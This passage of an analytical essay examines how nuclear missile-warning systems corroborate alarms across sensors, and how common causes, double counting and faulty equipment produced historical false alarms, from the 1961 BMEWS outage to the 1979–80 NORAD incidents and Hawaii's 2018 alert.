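Infrared satellites have improved a great deal since 1985. Forden guessed on Arms Control Wonk that the newer ones took an image at least once a second, instead of every ten seconds. A faster rate gives more points along a track and makes it harder to mistake a natural event for a missile, but he advised against relying on this too much. *Space Force’s first next-gen missile warning launch pushed to 2026* (Albon, 2025) reported that the first next-generation satellite was delayed, and in October 2026 the Space Force was still preparing to field its new system.

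Better satellites can provide the first warning sooner, but by Marsh's figures even an instant report and threat label would save only two and a half minutes. They would not speed up radar detection, because the missile must first rise above the radar's horizon. To get the second detection sooner, a country has to put radars closer to the launch site or where they can detect the missile from above.

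Some of the progress has been in identifying missiles. Rocket motors differ in the composition and temperature of their exhaust gases, according to The Star's *Explainer-How the US tracks ballistic missile launches* (2024), and these signatures can quickly reveal which missile is flying. Satellites and radars together can also determine the launch angle and the highest point of the missile's path. This information helps an officer recognise a test, but it doesn't help radar detect the missile any sooner.

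There are no current public figures to compare with Marsh's. SI 534-16 lists ten measures of performance for theatre warning, but the government redacted them before releasing the document. Hayes believes they include the time needed to obtain dual phenomenology.

### Weapons that fly low

Low flight is a bigger problem for radar confirmation than speed. A land-based missile reaches about seven kilometres a second, but it climbs to around 1,000 kilometres. Geometry shows that a ground radar can detect an object at that height from about 3,400 kilometres away. A glide vehicle is a weapon that a rocket lifts to high speed and releases to glide through the upper air. If it glides at an altitude of 50 kilometres, it comes over the radar's horizon only when it is about 800 kilometres away. At five kilometres a second, it covers that distance in less than three minutes.

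The rocket that launches a glide vehicle is as bright as any other, so satellites should still give a first warning, but radar confirmation may come very late. More sensitive satellites might track the glider by the heat of its skin, but that would be more infrared evidence and would not satisfy a rule that requires radar.

The first detection may also fail with cruise missiles and bombers, because their jet engines are much fainter than a large rocket motor. Warning satellites can detect an aircraft when it switches on its afterburners, which burn extra fuel in the exhaust, and Hayes mentions a US project that used such detections of Soviet Backfire bombers. But a bomber normally cruises without afterburners, and a cruise missile can fly its whole route on a small engine. A ground radar has a clear line of sight to a missile 100 metres up only within about 36 kilometres, a distance the missile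 covers in less than two and a half minutes at 900 kilometres an hour.

Northern Canada and Alaska have a separate chain of 47 radars, the North Warning System, to watch for aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes it as 1970s technology and reports that it cannot detect bombers, cruise missiles or drones that fly too low or too far away. Marsh found in 1985 that the United States had no policy for cruise missile launches, and left them out of most of her analysis. Hayes doubts that a warning system focused on ballistic missiles can reliably track cruise missiles and drones even now. The National Institute for Public Policy (2023), an American think tank, warned that inadequate sensors would in some scenarios prevent US forces from consistently countering dangerous missiles.

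If a sensor would probably miss a real cruise missile attack, its failure to detect one is not evidence against the attack. An officer with one radar track of a low-flying object may never get a satellite detection, whether the object is a missile, a civilian aircraft or a flock of birds. Other independent sources can help. A bomber takes hours to cross the Arctic, so NORAD can send fighters to look at it, but a cruise missile fired close to the coast from a submarine or a disguised ship may leave no time for that.

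### When the second sensor reports nothing

Missing confirmation therefore means either that there was no attack or that the second sensor couldn't detect it. The hundredfold drop in the example holds only if the radar was working, with a clear view and enough time to detect a missile.

An enemy could block a radar's view by exploding a nuclear weapon high above it. Postol (2022), in slides on Russia's warning system, shows how X-rays from the explosion would strip electrons from the air 60 to 80 kilometres up, creating a layer that would absorb the radar's signal. A blank radar screen after such an explosion would not be reassuring, although the flash itself should alert other sensors.

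Neglect can have a similar effect. Barrett imagines a Russia that has lost its only geostationary warning satellite and has a northern radar that keeps failing tests. One remaining satellite detects flares near the American missile fields before orbital debris destroys the satellite. The flares could be missiles, burning gas or sunlight on high clouds. Officers in Moscow would have to judge how much to trust a lack of radar detections and whether someone had sabotaged the satellite.

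On 22 September 1979, the American satellite Vela 6911, which monitored for nuclear tests, detected a double flash of light from somewhere over the South Atlantic or Indian Ocean. A nuclear explosion in the air flashes twice because its glowing shock wave cools while hiding the hotter gas inside, then becomes transparent and lets the light from that gas out. Both of the satellite's light sensors recorded this pattern, but its cause is still disputed. Wright and De Geer, in *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*, review what the other satellites did and didn't detect.

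Two other working Vela satellites detected no flash. Nor did two DSP satellites whose flash detectors covered part of the same area, and a search of their infrared data also found nothing. But operators had stopped the manoeuvres that kept the ageing Velas properly spaced, which left gaps in their coverage, and cloud covered much of the region. If a real explosion had an even chance of escaping the other satellites for these reasons, their failure to detect one would only halve the odds that it had happened. Wright and De Geer write that nobody considered the lack of confirmation a problem for the nuclear explanation.

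The White House appointed eight scientists, led by Jack Ruina of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to examine the evidence. In 1980 they concluded that the signal was "probably not" from a nuclear explosion, mainly because of a mismatch between the satellite's two sensors. Their readings of a distant flash should have a fixed ratio, as they did during the first pulse, but the ratio was different in the second. This suggested a source close to the satellite. The panel proposed that a tiny meteoroid had struck the satellite and knocked off debris, which then reflected sunlight into the sensors. Two sensors of the same type on one satellite cannot provide dual phenomenology, but a mismatch between them can still suggest that something nearby set them off.

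Wright and De Geer think that the panel gave this clue too much weight. The two sensors' readings also diverged during confirmed explosions, including a French test in 1974, though later in the flash. The panel had compared the 1979 signal with those of 12 known explosions, but it cut off each of the 12 records where the divergence began. Wright and De Geer also argue that most debris from a collision would have flown away from the sensors' field of view, and that the satellite's age could explain why the 1979 readings diverged early. Their argument seriously weakens the case for a meteoroid, but the flash data alone can't prove an explosion. In a companion paper, they look for support in traces of radioactivity and underwater sound.

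## When do two sources make the same mistake?

The 96% chance of attack in the earlier example is based on the assumption that no single fault or event misleads both the satellites and the radar. Even if such a fault or event is rare, it can remove most of the benefit of a second sensor.

### What a rare common cause costs

If 1% of the satellites' false alarms come with a radar false alarm from the same cause, and the satellites give one false alarm a year, both systems will falsely report an attack at the same time about once a century, instead of once in 52,600 years. A real attack still begins about once in 1,900 years. There are then about 19 false double alarms for every real one, so a double alarm means only about a 5% chance of attack.

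In terms of Bayes' rule, the radar alarm has lost most of its weight. When the satellites have given a false alarm, the probability that the radar gives one too is now about 1 in 100, up from 1.9 in 100,000. The radar's likelihood ratio drops from 52,000 to about 99, and 0.00052 × 99 gives odds of about 0.05. Reducing the radar's own false alarms would barely help, because chance coincidences cause only a tiny fraction of the false double alarms. Almost everything depends on how often the two systems share a cause:

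| Satellite false alarms that share a cause with a radar false alarm | How often both falsely report an attack | Chance of attack when both report one |
|---|---|---|
| None | Once in 52,600 years | 96% |
| 1 in 10,000 | Once in 8,400 years | 81% |
| 1 in 1,000 | Once in 980 years | 34% |
| 1 in 100 | Once in 100 years | 5% |
| 1 in 10 | Once in 10 years | 0.5% |

Nobody can directly measure the share of satellite false alarms that come with a matching radar false alarm. To show with 95% confidence that it is below 1%, operators would need about 300 satellite false alarms without a matching radar alarm, which would take 300 years. Historical incidents don't provide an estimate either. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) collects 60 incidents but does not turn them into probabilities, because experts disagree about how close each one came to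 war. The practical alternative is to look for things that two sources share, such as a cable, a power supply or exposure to the sun.

### A shared link

Early on 24 November 1961, officers at the Strategic Air Command's headquarters in Omaha lost contact with the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), the radars for detecting missiles crossing the Arctic. Their lines to the air defence headquarters in Colorado Springs were dead too. According to *4-Minute Nightmare* (Fryklund, 1962), a newspaper report that made the incident public, they reasoned that destroying the radars would be a logical first move in a Soviet attack. An equipment fault seemed unlikely to them because duplicate circuits were supposed to make a simultaneous failure impossible. Their commander, General Thomas Power, ordered the alert bombers to taxi to the runways. Contact returned after about four minutes.

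The duplicate lines all ran together at one point, where the trouble occurred. The Pentagon would not tell Fryklund the exact cause, but a list of incidents from the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, a disarmament group, identifies it as an overheated motor at a relay station in Colorado. The list draws on *The Limits of Safety* (1993), political scientist Scott Sagan's study, based on military records, of accidents and false warnings in the US nuclear forces. According to the list, Omaha lost contact with three radar sites, but Fryklund's figure of two fits the date better, because the third site, at Fylingdales in England, did not open until 1963.

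The officers had two signs of an attack, the silent radars and the silent headquarters, but both came from one fault. Suppose half of all real attacks would begin by cutting off the radars, half would cut off the headquarters, and ordinary faults silence each 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year. Each silence then has a likelihood ratio of 500. An officer who treated them as independent would multiply the odds of an attack by 250,000, which raises the example's prior probability of 1 in 100 million to 1 in 400. If the same fault always silences both, the second silence adds no evidence, and the probability of an attack is 1 in 200,000.

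According to the foundation's list, a B-52 bomber on patrol near Thule, Greenland, radioed the radar station there and reported that the station had not been attacked. This was a good check because the bomber's radio did not depend on the relay station in Colorado.

Six years later, a bomber on the same kind of patrol nearly became the common cause of a false alarm. By then, Thule had three links to NORAD: direct radio, a radio relay through the bomber, and a "bomb alarm", a detector that would signal the flash of a nuclear explosion. On 21 January 1968, the bomber caught fire and crashed seven miles from the base. The conventional explosives in its nuclear weapons went off without causing a nuclear explosion, but the weapons' design at the time could not guarantee that outcome. A nuclear explosion close to the base could have silenced both radio links and set off the bomb alarm, just as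 an attack on Thule would have.

Distant detectors can fail together, as two bomb alarms in different cities did during the great power cut in the north-eastern United States in November 1965. Every alarm in the area should have shown yellow, for a loss of power or contact, but these two showed red, for a nuclear explosion, because of circuit errors. A blackout and two red lights were what one might expect from a real attack, and the command centre of the Office of Emergency Planning went on full alert.

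### A shared environment

AGU's *1967 solar storm nearly took US to brink of war* recounts how interference hit the radars at all three BMEWS sites on 23 May 1967. The sites were in Alaska, Greenland and England, so a broken part at one could not explain the interference at the others. Commanders mistook the interference for Soviet jamming, which they regarded as a possible act of war.

The sites were thousands of kilometres apart, but all their radars worked at 440 megahertz, and the sun was low in the sky at every site. *The May 1967 great storm and radio disruption event*, by Knipp, Ramsay and colleagues, traces the interference to a burst of radio waves from a solar flare. At 606 megahertz, the burst reached 373,000 solar flux units, the standard measure of the sun's radio output. A mobile-phone mast facing the sun can begin to have trouble at about 1,000 units. No observatory was measuring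 at 440 megahertz, but Knipp and colleagues consider it virtually certain that the burst was extremely strong there too.

Observatories using another kind of instrument exposed the error. They sent reports to a small solar forecasting office that the Air Force had recently set up inside NORAD's headquarters, and its forecasters told commanders that the sun was the likely cause. Bomber crews had already prepared for take-off. EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* reports that some apparently got as far as the runway, though no detailed accounts from the individual bases exist. The observatories' records firmly establish that the radio burst happened. The evidence that the forecasters prevented a dangerous response is weaker, because it comes partly from the memories of participants, some of whom co-wrote the study.

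The flare also disrupted the long-range radio that the Strategic Air Command used to reach its aircraft. If the bombers had taken off because of the apparent jamming, commanders might have had trouble calling them back. The same flare could therefore have caused the mistake and kept commanders from correcting it.

Knipp and colleagues also quote an Air Force history in which a NORAD radar displayed "multiple inbounds" (incoming objects) during a flare in July 2002, although no objects were approaching.

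The United States had no warning satellites in regular service in 1967. Today, officers could check whether infrared satellites had detected any launches, but a solar flare can disturb satellites too. Its light and radio waves reach the Earth in about eight minutes, and fast protons that can damage satellites may arrive in as little as 20. Because a radio burst can last for hours, a flare could disrupt radars and satellites at the same time. It would probably cause noise or lost data, which could keep officers from checking one sensor against the other. But it is very unlikely to falsely confirm an attack by producing matching missile tracks in both.

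### Coincidence, and the crisis behind it

When the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962, its missile warning radars faced north. The Air Force hurriedly turned three other radars towards the island in a project code-named Falling Leaves. The main radar was at Moorestown, New Jersey. The other two, at Laredo, Texas, and Thomasville, Alabama, were meant to confirm its detections.

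Just before 9 a.m. on 28 October, Moorestown's operators told NORAD that a missile from Cuba would land 18 miles west of Tampa, Florida, at 9:02. According to *Six Close Calls During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Wright, 2015), someone was running a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba, to check the site's software and displays. As it ran, a real satellite rose over the horizon exactly where a missile from Cuba would have appeared. The operators rechecked their data, which seemed to confirm the attack, but 9:02 passed without an explosion.

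Two safeguards should have caught the error. An office normally told the radar operators which satellites to expect, but it had taken on other work because of the crisis. The two backup radars were not ready. *The Air Defense Command in the Cuban Crisis*, a military history from the time by McMullen, Volan and colleagues, records that technicians began converting the Thomasville radar on 27 October and finished on the 29th. The Laredo radar began operating only on the evening of the 28th.

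Such a coincidence is more likely than it sounds. Suppose that ten satellites a day rise in the relevant part of the sky, that operators take five minutes to identify each, and that they run one test a day. An unidentified satellite is then in view 3.5% of the time. Over a month, the chance that at least one test overlaps with an unidentified satellite is about 65%. These figures are invented, but they show why the missing satellite forecasts mattered, since operators could have used them to identify each satellite almost at once.

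The tape and the satellite were unrelated, but the failures around them shared a cause, the Cuban crisis. It gave the radar a new task, kept the satellite office busy with other work, and led the Air Force to put the system into service before its backups were ready. An engineer who multiplied the normal failure rates of these safeguards would have badly underestimated the chance that all of them would be missing on the same morning.

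That evening, Laredo's operators mistook a satellite for two possible missiles over Georgia. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, NORAD could not tell that the warning came from Laredo. It attributed the warning to Moorestown and therefore gave it more weight, and Moorestown did not correct the error. By the time NORAD's commander heard of the warning, nobody had reported an impact.

An earlier incident involved a real missile. On 26 October, the Air Force fired a Titan II from Florida on a test flight over the Atlantic without telling the radar operators at Moorestown. They watched it for a few tense minutes until they could tell from its course that it was heading away from the United States. A second radar could also have detected the missile in those first minutes, which would have seemed to confirm an attack. Afterward, the Air Force arranged to notify the radar sites of tests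 in advance.

*Operation Falling Leaves* (Kelly, 2012) quotes Sagan, who found at least three false warnings in the operators' logs, unit histories and interviews. The official reports on Falling Leaves present none of them as a serious incident, and the public knew almost nothing about them for decades. An estimate of how often sources fail from a common cause would therefore probably be too low if it relied on official summaries.

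### One report that counts twice

Two messages may seem to confirm each other when both come from the same reading. For example, a satellite alarm might reach a command post directly and again through an ally's intelligence summary. If a computer treats the two messages as independent, it multiplies the odds of attack by 52,000 twice and reports a 96% chance. Only one sensor has detected anything, so the computer should multiply the odds only once, which leaves the chance at 1 in 1,900.

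Two screens can show the same false attack if they receive it from the same computers. In November 1979, a simulated attack from NORAD's computers appeared at the same time at the Strategic Air Command and in the Pentagon's command centre, according to the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012). A Strategic Air Command officer who called the Pentagon would have heard that its display also showed missiles, but would have learned nothing more about whether the attack was real. Satellites and radars that showed no launches were better evidence, because the simulation had not passed through them.

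In networks that exchange estimates, double counting can also make a position look more exact than it is. Suppose a command post estimates a launch point with a typical error of 10 kilometres. Averaging two independent estimates of this quality would reduce the error to 10/√2, or about 7 kilometres. But if the second estimate is a copy of the first that has come back through another post, averaging them leaves both the point and its 10-kilometre error unchanged. A computer that treats the copies as independent will record an error of 7 kilometres after averaging two of them, and 5 kilometres after averaging four.

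One remedy is to attach to each report a list of the measurements behind it, so that the receiving computer can count each measurement once. If one post used a satellite reading and a radar reading, and another used the same satellite reading and a ship's radar, the computer combines three readings instead of four. To do this with likelihood ratios, it multiplies the two posts' ratios and divides by the ratio for the shared satellite reading. This works only if the list stays with the report at every step. People can easily leave it out of a telephone call or a written summary, and in 1962 NORAD did not know which radar was reporting.

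Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published a method in 1997 that does not need the list. Covariance intersection combines two estimates safely even when nobody knows how much they depend on each other. For errors in one direction, its formula is

1/P = ω/A + (1 − ω)/B

where A and B are the squares of the two estimates' typical errors, P is the square of the combined error, and ω is a weight between 0 and 1. The computer chooses the weight that makes the combined uncertainty smallest. If both errors are 10 kilometres, the result is 10 kilometres whatever the weight, so a copied estimate gains nothing.

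Covariance intersection can still benefit from sensors with different strengths. Suppose one sensor locates a launch to within 5 kilometres east to west and 20 kilometres north to south, and another does the reverse. With equal weights, the method gives a combined error of 6.9 kilometres in each direction. The usual formula for independent sensors, 1/P = 1/A + 1/B, gives 4.9 kilometres, which is too low if the sensors share errors. Covariance intersection never understates the error if the original error estimates were right.

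A similarly cautious rule for two matching attack alarms would take the square root of each likelihood ratio before multiplying them. Because √52,000 × √52,000 = 52,000, the second alarm would add nothing, and the chance of an attack would stay at 1 in 1,900 even if the satellites and the radar were independent. A computer that cannot trace where its reports came from must therefore either risk counting one reading twice or discard real corroboration.

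### Do separately written programs fail separately?

Two computers that run the same faulty program will make the same mistake. Engineers sometimes ask separate teams to write programs for the same task, then combine the programs' outputs by vote. This protects against programming errors best if the teams' mistakes are independent. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether they were independent in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986).

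Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a missile-defence program to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They worked separately from the same specification. The researchers accepted each version only after it passed 200 random test cases. They then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program.

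Six of the programs made no errors, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and the worst failed on slightly under 1% of the inputs. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed together. Students at different universities had made similar mistakes. For example, several compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds the numbers.

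Separate programs were still useful. Based on the published figures, a majority vote among three randomly chosen versions would have been wrong on about 37 inputs in a million, compared with about 702 for an average single version. Voting would therefore have cut errors about 19-fold. If the versions had failed independently, however, the vote would have been wrong on only about one input in a million.

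The experiment used students and one fairly small program, so its numbers don't apply to military software. But it shows that keeping programmers apart isn't enough to make their errors independent. They all worked from the same specification and found the same parts of the problem hard. Separately trained AI models can also share errors.

### A common cause on purpose

An adversary who wants to deceive a warning system has a reason to mislead several sources at once. Records of past accidents are a poor guide to such deception, because the adversary can choose a method that has never caused a false alarm.

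The deception might be false data in a network, or a real object that looks like a missile to every sensor. Barrett mentions that terrorists could launch a rocket resembling a Russian or American one, but he also cites earlier work that found terrorism much less likely than other events to cause a false alarm. Authentication can show that a message came from a genuine sensor, but that sensor may have detected a decoy.

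Synthetic media could provide false confirmation from outside the sensor network. An officer with an ambiguous alarm might look for news of a launch or a statement from the other country's leader, and find a fabricated video. Twenty news sites repeating that video would still be one source. The danger is greatest if the same adversary also caused the sensor alarm, because the officer would then see two usually independent kinds of evidence agree.

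Losing a sensor also weakens corroboration. In May 2024, Ukrainian drones hit a warning radar station at Armavir in southern Russia, and satellite images showed damage. Days later, a drone targeted another warning radar near Orsk, more than 1,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Neither radar faces the northern route that American land-based missiles would take. A Ukrainian official told the *Washington Post* that the aim was to make it harder for Russia to track Ukrainian forces. American officials worried about how Russia might react to losing part of its nuclear warning system.

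The danger of such a loss depends partly on whether officers know its cause. The 1961 example assumed that half of all real attacks begin by silencing a radar and that ordinary faults silence it 0.1% of the time. Under those assumptions, an unexplained radar failure during a satellite alarm raises the chance of an attack from 1 in 1,900 to about 1 in 5. If officers know that a third country's drone damaged the radar the week before, its silence is not evidence of an attack and the chance stays at 1 in 1,900, but they still have no radar to check the alarm.

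### Making a real attack look harmless

An attacker might instead want officers to dismiss a true warning. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* (2018) uses the 1941 attack on Pearl Harbor as its model. Two American radar operators detected a large group of aircraft 137 miles away, tested their equipment and found no fault. They reported the aircraft to headquarters, which told them these were friendly bombers. This was plausible because some American bombers were due that morning.

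A naval officer and a nuclear detection specialist warn in the article that an adversary could deliberately supply the harmless explanation, for example by persuading officers that a nuclear explosion high above the Earth was a meteorite. An adversary could also cause false alarms in advance, so that operators become reluctant to report a real attack. In the earlier example, if the satellites gave ten false alarms a year instead of one, the chance that any one alarm is real would fall from 1 in 1,900 to about 1 in 19,000. Operators would then be right, given what they knew, to take each alarm less seriously, which would help the attacker.

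Requiring agreement between sensors also makes it easier to miss an attack. Researchers describe a "silent sensor syndrome" in the network that detects nuclear explosions, where software may report an event only if several sensors have registered it. One of them manages research on these sensors and has a professional interest in getting more of them, but the arithmetic supports the point. If two independent sensors each detect 90% of events, both will detect only 81%, and with three such sensors, all three will detect only 73%. If every sensor must agree, an attacker can stop the report by disabling any one of them. Commanders can avoid this by allowing a report from the sensors that still work, but if only one is left, there would be no independent check on its false alarms.

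## How can operators check where a warning came from?

Officers can only check one sensor against another if a sensor produced the warning. NORAD spokesmen told Hart and Goldwater that its computers or communications equipment sent out false information perhaps two or three times a year, when no missile, fire or cloud had caused it. In the earlier example, the satellites give one false alarm a year, and an alarm means a 1 in 1,900 chance of attack. If equipment faults add three false alarms a year, the chance falls to about 1 in 7,700. An officer who calls the satellites' ground station and learns that they did detect something can rule out those faults, which returns the chance to 1 in 1,900. The call can't raise it further because the satellites may be wrong.

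A provenance check therefore involves several separate questions, and a check that answers one may be useless for another:

| Question | Checks that can answer it |
|---|---|
| Did a sensor produce this? | Calling the sensor site, or looking at data that comes directly from it |
| Is it live or a test? | Exercise labels, separate test equipment, advance notice of tests |
| Did anything alter it on the way? | Error-detecting codes, digital signatures, comparing the message sent with the one received |
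| Is the claim true? | A different kind of sensor, and context |

The Soviet alarm of September 1983 was false, even though it came from a working satellite in live operation and the communication links were apparently intact. The American alarms of 1979 and 1980 were easier to expose because no sensor had detected anything.

### The test attack of 9 November 1979

In 1979, NORAD was testing software for its new 427M computer system on the same computers that handled live warnings. On 9 November, a test scenario simulating a mass Soviet attack got into the live system. Defense Secretary Brown told President Carter, in an explanation attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), that NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. The National Security Archive gives a total of 1,400 missiles. The system automatically passed the warning to command centres in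 the United States, Canada and Britain.

Data directly from the sensors exposed the error. Within a minute, officers at the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed discrepancies that a real mass attack could not have produced, and NORAD's staff began to notice them at about the same time. The infrared satellites and their links were working normally but showed no launches. The radars were also working and had detected none of the submarine-launched missiles.

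The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, which by Brown's account judged the attack false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that NORAD made its assessment eight minutes after the test data appeared. The two figures may start from different moments.

Meanwhile, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, without the president aboard, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Accounts differ on whether the nuclear forces reacted. Brown wrote that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and no nuclear forces went on higher alert. *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* instead describes missile crews on the highest alert and bomber crews boarding their planes. Brown wrote his memo within two weeks of the alarm. It was top secret, so he was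 not writing for the public, but he did want to reassure the president. Hart and Goldwater said the next year that the Strategic Air Command had standing instructions to alert the bomber force on any indication of attack. That makes the second version plausible but does not settle the question.

The simulated attack was part of a software test, and nobody could explain how it reached the live display. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats the popular explanation that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake, which the National Security Archive calls a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the precise failure could not be replicated. Officers learned within minutes that the attack was false, but months later investigators still did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused the alarm.

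### The faulty chip of June 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that its lines to them were open. These messages had the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. In late May and early June 1980, the multiplexer, the device that assembled the messages, replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random. Investigators blamed a chip that cost 46 cents. The binary codes for 0 and 2 differ by one digit, so a single wrong bit is enough to make a line check look like a real attack warning.

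Brown described the main incident, on 3 June, in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). It began at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington:

| Minutes after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Strategic Air Command's display shows two missiles, then 200 |
| Under 2 | The command sends bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 6 | Its display shows 2,020 missiles, apparently from the Arctic radars |
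| 12 | The Pentagon's display begins to show 200 missiles |
| Between 12 and 32 | The Pentagon holds a missile display conference, then a threat assessment conference |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 | The Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

At one point the Pentagon's display showed 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed.

NORAD's own screen never showed an attack, because its data bypassed the multiplexer. When the Strategic Air Command telephoned about the missiles on its display, NORAD's staff could answer that they had no sign of any. The call was useful this time because the fault lay between NORAD and the Strategic Air Command, whereas in 1979 NORAD's own screen had shown an attack.

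According to Hart and Goldwater, three observations persuaded the command posts that the warning was false: no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different posts were receiving different numbers. Comparing screens helped this time because the chip corrupted each post's messages differently. The direct sensor data was a good check, as it had been in 1979. Budura (1980) reports in *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper, that the Pave Paws radar data sent directly to the posts contained no reports of missiles.

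The command posts recognised the error within minutes, but the alert lasted more than half an hour. The Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference partly to end the incident by making sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the conference also set off routine protective measures. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no attack, and stayed up for several hours. The president's airborne command post moved into position for take-off but stayed on the ground, and no bombers taxied or took off.

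Robert Gates, who later headed the CIA, wrote that Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, heard of one of these alarms at three in the morning. His military assistant, William Odom, telephoned to say that 250 Soviet missiles were coming, then called again to say there were 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call the president, Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 account places this in November 1979, but the details fit 3 June 1980 better. The hour matches, the displays that night showed 220 and 2,020 missiles, and Odom later wrote that he had monitored the night's conference call. If the story is accurate, Brzezinski got the result of the source check only just in time. Gates was retelling what Brzezinski had told him, so the exact minutes deserve little weight.

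The same fault had displayed 2,020 missiles for six seconds on 28 May, which was too short for anyone to react. After 3 June, NORAD installed software to catch the fault and ran the computers in the same configuration to reproduce it. The fault returned on 6 June, and the software missed it. The Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,000 land-based missiles, and bomber crews started their engines again. This time, a missile display conference began within two minutes, NORAD immediately reported that it had no confidence in the displays, and the alert ended after 17 minutes. The president's airborne command post did not move, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980).

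Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to starting a nuclear war. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, wrote in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis". Both judgments may be right, because American officers could check their own warning system, but Soviet officers could see only the American reaction. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the 1979 alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". When journalists asked in 1980 whether an American alert might set off a Soviet one, a US defence official would not rule it out.

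The two senators also asked whether the controllers could have dealt with a real attack if stray data had come first. An officer who has just traced one set of missile warnings to a bad chip might reasonably expect the next set to have the same cause.

### What NORAD changed

NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before the 1979 alarm, but its request was refused for lack of funds. In March 1980, its commander, Hartinger, still listed a separate test facility among the major actions to come. The facility opened in Colorado Springs that September and cost $16 million. It was a working equivalent of the warning computers, so engineers could test software there instead of on the live system. GAO concluded that an alarm like the one in 1979 should not recur.

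That conclusion is reasonable for NORAD's own software, but moving those tests still left some simulations in the warning network. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980) describes tests at a Pave Paws radar that was not yet in service. The system mistook one simulated target for a real one, and NORAD held a missile display conference about it. Sensor sites also need to test their equipment, as the operators at Moorestown were doing with their tape in 1962.

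After the June alarms, NORAD stopped using blank attack warnings to check its lines and switched to ordinary test messages. This was probably the most valuable repair, because it removed the fields that the faulty chip had filled with false missile counts. NORAD also installed a display that showed it, for the first time, what the other posts were receiving, and required its commander to approve every outgoing warning. New software traced each message through its preparation to check that the output matched the input.

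The engineers also added error-detecting codes. The simplest is a parity bit, an extra binary digit that makes the number of 1s in a message even. If one bit changes in transit, the number of 1s becomes odd and the receiver can detect the error. Changing 0000 to 0200 would fail this check because it alters one bit. But changing 0000 to 2020 alters two, so the number of 1s stays even, and a single parity bit for the whole field would have missed the false count of 2,020 missiles.

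NORAD therefore also used a cyclic redundancy check. The sender's computer treats the whole message as one long binary number, divides it by an agreed number using a special kind of arithmetic, and attaches the remainder. The receiver repeats the division and compares the remainders. With a 16-bit remainder, only about 1 in 65,500 randomly scrambled messages would pass. But the sender has to calculate the remainder before the message reaches equipment that might corrupt it. If the faulty multiplexer had corrupted a message and then calculated the remainder, the false message would have passed.

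The Strategic Air Command changed its response as well. Its duty officer had been told to alert the bomber force on any indication of attack. Under the new rule, according to Budura, the command would wait until NORAD reported medium or high confidence in its system, or until data arrived directly from the sensors. Hart and Goldwater say this applied "under most conditions". A fault in NORAD's messages would no longer be enough to make crews start their engines, but the rule could also delay the response to a real attack.

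Nobody was entirely sure which part had failed. Brown told Carter in July 1980 that NORAD could not get the suspected chip to fail again in tests. The new message format and the display of outgoing messages were useful whatever the cause. GAO (1985) found that other weaknesses remained. The system still used incompatible computers, and its central command post did not yet have an uninterruptible power supply.

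### Labels, duplicate messages and two-action release

Hayes describes several procedures in SI 534-16, the 2011 US instruction, for keeping false reports out of the network. An operator who reports a launch by voice in a drill begins with "exercise, exercise, exercise". A theatre warning unit that has released a false report must immediately send a cancellation and tell the users on a conference call. If a fault keeps producing false reports, the unit can shut down its transmission system until someone fixes it.

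Warning messages travel by two links at once, so the correlation centre receives many of them twice. Its computer removes the second copy, which prevents the double counting described earlier. Comparing the two copies before removing one could reveal that a message had changed on one of the links.

In peacetime, a theatre warning operator must take two separate actions to release a warning, which prevents a release by a slip of the hand. Hayes notes that this is not a two-person rule, because the same operator can take both actions. An operator who wrongly believes that a missile is flying can therefore still release a false warning.

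The site commander can waive the rule in a crisis, but doing so saves little time, because a second press probably takes only a second or two. It also removes a protection against slips when operators are under the most stress and a false report could do the most harm.

### Hawaii's drill

On the morning of 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii received an official alert that a ballistic missile was on its way, with the words "THIS IS NOT A DRILL". The alert was sent during a drill, according to an investigation by the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates the US alert system. At a change of shift, a supervisor at the state's emergency management agency had tested the incoming staff without warning them, by playing a recorded call supposedly from the US military's Pacific Command. The recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but it also contained the sentence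 "this is not a drill".

The officer who sent the alert later reported hearing that sentence but not the word "exercise". The software asked for confirmation, and the officer clicked "yes". This step was effectively a two-action release, and it failed because the officer meant to send the alert. Other officers in the room had understood that the call was an exercise, so a rule requiring a second person's approval would probably have stopped the alert. Hawaii later introduced such a rule.

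State officials learned from Pacific Command within a few minutes that there was no missile. But their agency had no correction ready to send, and phones did not receive one until 38 minutes after the alert, which is longer than a land-based missile takes to fly between Russia and the United States.

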